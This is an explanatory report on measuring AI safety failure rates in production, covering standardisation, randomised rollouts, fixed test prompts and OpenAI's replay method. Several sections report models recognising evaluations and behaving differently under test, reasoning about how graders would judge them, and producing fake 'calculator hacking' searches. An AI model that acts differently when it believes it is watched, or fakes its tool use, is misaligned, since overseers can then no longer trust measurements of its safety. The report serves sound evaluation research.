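An outside evaluator can restart a window when one of these methods finds a change, then measure the failure rate again. The change doesn't show whether the model became safer or less safe. Finding no change is also weak evidence that everyone gets the same version. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect an hourly test about once every five days, too rarely to shift a 24-hour average for long. The prompt "x" would be unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so the test could show no change even if a different model answered the risky requests.

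## Telling a change of model from a change of use

A developer who labels every sample with its model version may find that the new version fails more often than the old one. The new version may be less safe, or people may have begun asking for riskier things around the time of its release. The labels aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the two versions answered different requests.

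In an invented example, the developer sorts chats into ordinary ones and sensitive ones, such as conversations about violence or suicide. The new version has a lower failure rate in both groups, but sensitive chats grow from 10% to 30% of traffic:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 turns in ordinary chats | 10 | 8 |
| Failures per 100,000 turns in sensitive chats | 100 | 80 |
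| Sensitive chats as a share of traffic | 10% | 30% |
| Failures per 100,000 turns overall | 19 | 29.6 |

The new version fails 20% less often in each group, yet the overall rate rises by more than half. This is Simpson's paradox again, this time caused by a change in the mix of requests rather than the mix of versions. A developer who saw only the overall rate might withdraw the safer version.

### Comparing versions on one traffic mix

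The developer can correct for this by applying both versions' rates to the same mix of chats, a method called standardisation. Demographers use it to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. If *w*ⱼ is the share of group *j* in the chosen mix and θⱼ is a version's failure rate in that group, the standardised rate is

Σ *w*ⱼ θⱼ.

On the old mix, the new version's rate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 80, or 15.2 failures per 100,000 turns, compared with 19 for the old version. If the developer had kept the old version, its rate on the new mix would now be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100, or 37, compared with 29.6 for the new version. The new version's rate is 20% lower on both mixes.

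The choice of mix matters when a new version improves in one group of chats and gets worse in another. If the new version's rates were 5 in ordinary chats and 120 in sensitive ones, its overall rate would be lower than the old version's on the old mix (16.5 against 19) but higher on the new mix (39.5 against 37). The developer should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results, and also report each group's rate.

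In the original example, the misleading rise is easier to detect than the real improvement. By the earlier formula for comparing two windows, detecting the overall rise from 19 to 29.6 with 80% power takes about 340,000 graded turns per version, while detecting the standardised fall from 19 to 15.2 takes about 1.7 million. A developer with half a million turns per version would probably find that the overall rise is significant and the standardised fall is not.

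Standardisation corrects only for shifts between the groups the developer has defined. If requests within the sensitive group become more explicit, the new version still receives harder requests than the old one did. Finer groups help, but they soon contain too few failures to give usable rates. The grouping should also depend only on what users write. A classifier that also read the responses might put a chat in the sensitive group because the new version answered it badly.

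Users' messages depend partly on the model. If the new version plays along with sexual role play, users may ask for more, which raises the share of sensitive turns. Standardising to the old mix then removes that part of the model's effect. Grouping conversations by their first message avoids some of this problem, but over several weeks people may learn what the model will do and open new conversations accordingly.

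### Variation under a single model

A failure rate can change a lot while the model stays the same. In the comparison of weekly rates described at the start, Williams and colleagues measured each change as a factor, so a doubling and a halving both count as 2. At the median, the variation under one model was larger than the change between successive models, but above the 75th percentile the change between models was larger.

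In a typical category, the rate changes no more after a release than it does without one, so comparing rates before and after a release is weak evidence about the model. A very large change is harder to explain as ordinary variation.

The weekly variation reflects system-prompt updates and sampling noise as well as changes in use. A developer that keeps a dated record of its system prompts could remove the effect of those updates by comparing only weeks with the same prompt.

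### Running both versions at once

The developer can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning users to the two versions during the same weeks. Both groups then send a similar mix of requests, the same news and holidays affect them, and the same grader labels the responses. In the invented example, about 30% of traffic would be sensitive in both groups, so the developer would measure rates of about 37 and 29.6 without having to sort chats into categories. Random assignment also balances unrecorded differences between users.

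A gradual rollout can separate a change of model from a change of use only if the developer picks at random which users get the new model. When OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, free users received it before paying users, so comparing the two versions during those hours would also have meant comparing free users with paying users. Both versions also need the same system prompt and filters, unless the developer wants to compare the model, prompt and filters as a whole.

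Assigning whole users to a model version is better than assigning single turns, so that a conversation doesn't switch versions halfway through. The standard error then has to allow for clustering by user, because one very active person can produce much of the difference between the groups.

Because people actually use both versions, this method captures how they adapt to each one, including the extra role play in the example above. But it exposes people to the new version before the developer knows how safe it is, so it can't replace testing before release. It is also slow, since telling a rate of 37 from one of 29.6 takes about 950,000 turns per version, or 38 days if the two versions share 50,000 graded turns a day. For rarer failures, the developer would have to keep the old version running for some users long after release.

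### Fixed prompts and recognition of tests

Fixed test prompts give both versions the same requests, and no user has to see the responses. But the prompts don't represent real use.

Williams and colleagues tried to convert the fixed-prompt scores into production rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the scores and production rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000 turns. The observed rate was 11.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so some of this error comes from the conversion and not from the prompts.

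A model may also recognise the prompts as a test. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 classed its own transcripts from each source as tests. It also shows how often the model had reasoned about oversight while writing them, for example about how a grader would judge its answer.

| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
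| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |

The signs that a conversation was a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When the model mistook a live conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

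A model that recognises a test when asked may rarely think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 classed nearly all the AIME transcripts as tests, but reasoned about oversight in only 1.46% of them. Models may also find it harder to tell tests from real use in ordinary chats than in agent tasks. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on chats, where guessing would score 0.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.95 on agent tasks.

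Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether coding agents respected warnings they came across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

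The purpose the models inferred for the test seems to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In a separate experiment, telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong objective shifted their results substantially in opposite directions. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers matched tests to real situations only approximately.

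This matters for comparing versions because a new version may interpret the same prompts differently. Suppose one version infers the right objective in 50% of its test runs and the next version does so in 70%. At the success rates above, the score would rise from 42% to 50%, even if the two versions behaved identically in real use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in this test still tended to do better in production, so the test kept some value for comparing models. But OpenAI also says that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Researchers may not notice the change. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. A developer who runs the same prompts on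 several releases should therefore also track how often each version recognises them as tests, and treat the measured rate as a minimum.

### How replay works

Replay uses real conversations but gives both versions the same ones. OpenAI's procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
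2. The new model writes the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for types of failure that no grader covers yet.
4. The researchers fix the graders' instructions and measure how often each type of failure occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same graders to live responses from the new model and check the forecast.

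To isolate the effect of the model, the developer also replays the same openings with the old version. A change in users' requests can't explain a difference between the two versions' results.

Testing both versions on the same openings can also reduce noise. Suppose the old version fails on 19 of 100,000 openings and the new one on 15, and that both fail on 10 of them. The difference of 4 comes from the 9 openings where only the old version failed and the 5 where only the new one did. Its standard error is √(9 + 5), or about 3.7. With separate samples of openings, it would be √(19 + 15), or about 5.8.

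Replay covers only the next response, so it misses failures that build up as a user reacts to the model. In preliminary experiments, the OpenAI researchers found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. The openings also contain the old model's earlier responses, and a conversation with the new model might never have reached that point. They don't include conversations with people who start using the product because of something only the new model can do.

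### How well replay predicts changes

Across the 13 large changes in disallowed content, replay predicted the right direction 12 times (92%), compared with 7 times (54%) for the fixed prompts. Replay was right in every case where the prompts were, and in five more. But three of those five concern extremism, where the prompts could not show any change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. Replay still did better, but the gap is narrower and the cases are few.

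Most of these predictions are also retrospective. Only four of the 13 changes were between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and replay predicted all four correctly. OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It then improved the replay system and replaced those forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results.

Replay predicted the wrong direction of change only for sexual content. It predicted a fall from 56.2 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1 to 37.8 for GPT-5.2, but the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. GPT-5.2 may have been safer on the same openings while users began asking for more sexual content, or the replay system may have differed from the live one in a way that affected the forecast. These four rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

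Replay predicts the size of a rate less well than its direction of change. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. An error of that size could hide many of the changes a developer wants to detect.

But some errors affect both versions alike and largely cancel when the developer compares the two. For harassment, replay gave forecasts of 37.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, far below the production rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing the two forecasts correctly suggests that the rate changed little, though it misses the small increase.

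### The two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the traffic changed, or because the replay system differs from the live one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own traffic. Let *A* be the failure rate of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's openings, *B* its rate on its own openings, and *C* its live rate. The total error is then

*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*).

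The model and the replay system are the same in *A* and *B*, so *A*/*B* measures the effect of different openings. The openings come from the same traffic in *B* and *C*, so *B*/*C* measures the effect of the replay system. The two errors can cancel. For example, the forecast would be correct by luck if the old openings doubled it and the replay system halved it.

The largest errors came mostly from the replay system. With a perfect replay system, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. That factor is also a rough measure of how much the change in openings between the two releases could affect GPT-5.4's failure rates. The effect is substantial but far smaller than the worst errors.

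Replay's worst miss was for calculator hacking, the fake searches that appeared with GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so replay predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. The 92% result excludes this miss because it covers only categories with a fixed-prompt score. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

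Williams and colleagues suspect that these errors arose mainly because they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. Tool use is a harder problem because a coding agent may read files, change them and call outside services hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

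The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge was shown a real session and an imitation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked those aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

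When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its failure rates roughly matched the real ones. The test covered only employees' tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code, so customers' work may be harder to imitate. OpenAI also warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in the imitated responses, which would bring back the problem of models recognizing tests.

### Which conversations to replay

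Replay also requires choosing a period from which to draw conversations. Conversations from a long period cover more kinds of use and are less affected by seasons, but recent ones are probably more like those the new model will have. Williams and colleagues chose a long period. Their GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January and their GPT-5.4 measurements from 12 to 26 March, so the two are about 6 to 15 weeks apart.

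In hindsight, replaying more recent conversations might have been better, because failure rates varied so much within each deployment. This conclusion is tentative, because changes to system prompts caused some of that variation, and replaying newer conversations would not remove that part.

In a moving average of live samples, a longer window mainly makes the estimate more precise by adding more turns. Replay differs because a service with millions of conversations a day can take all the openings it needs from a single week, so the main reason to go back further is to include rare or seasonal uses. A developer could replay a recent week for the main forecast and add older conversations to check for problems during periods such as school exams or elections.

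### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers who can't replay private conversations can use public ones instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with production rates.

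The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly showed which of two models had the lower production rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but unreliable for judging whether a particular failure has increased from one version to the next.

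Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which some graders use. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depends on the category, and in a related analysis with more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled when the grader could not see the reasoning.

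WildChat is weakest where use has changed most since 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six categories related to tools and long tasks than for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Many failures of a modern agent could not occur in conversations this short.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' chats with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. Among those eleven, both methods rated the same model as safer in 53 of 55 pairs.

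Differences in traffic can't explain that ranking, because every model received the same prompts. But Sheahan and Carroll had no production data from the other companies to check the ranking against, and they suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality instead of serious misalignment. A judge made by OpenAI might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing that judge with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.
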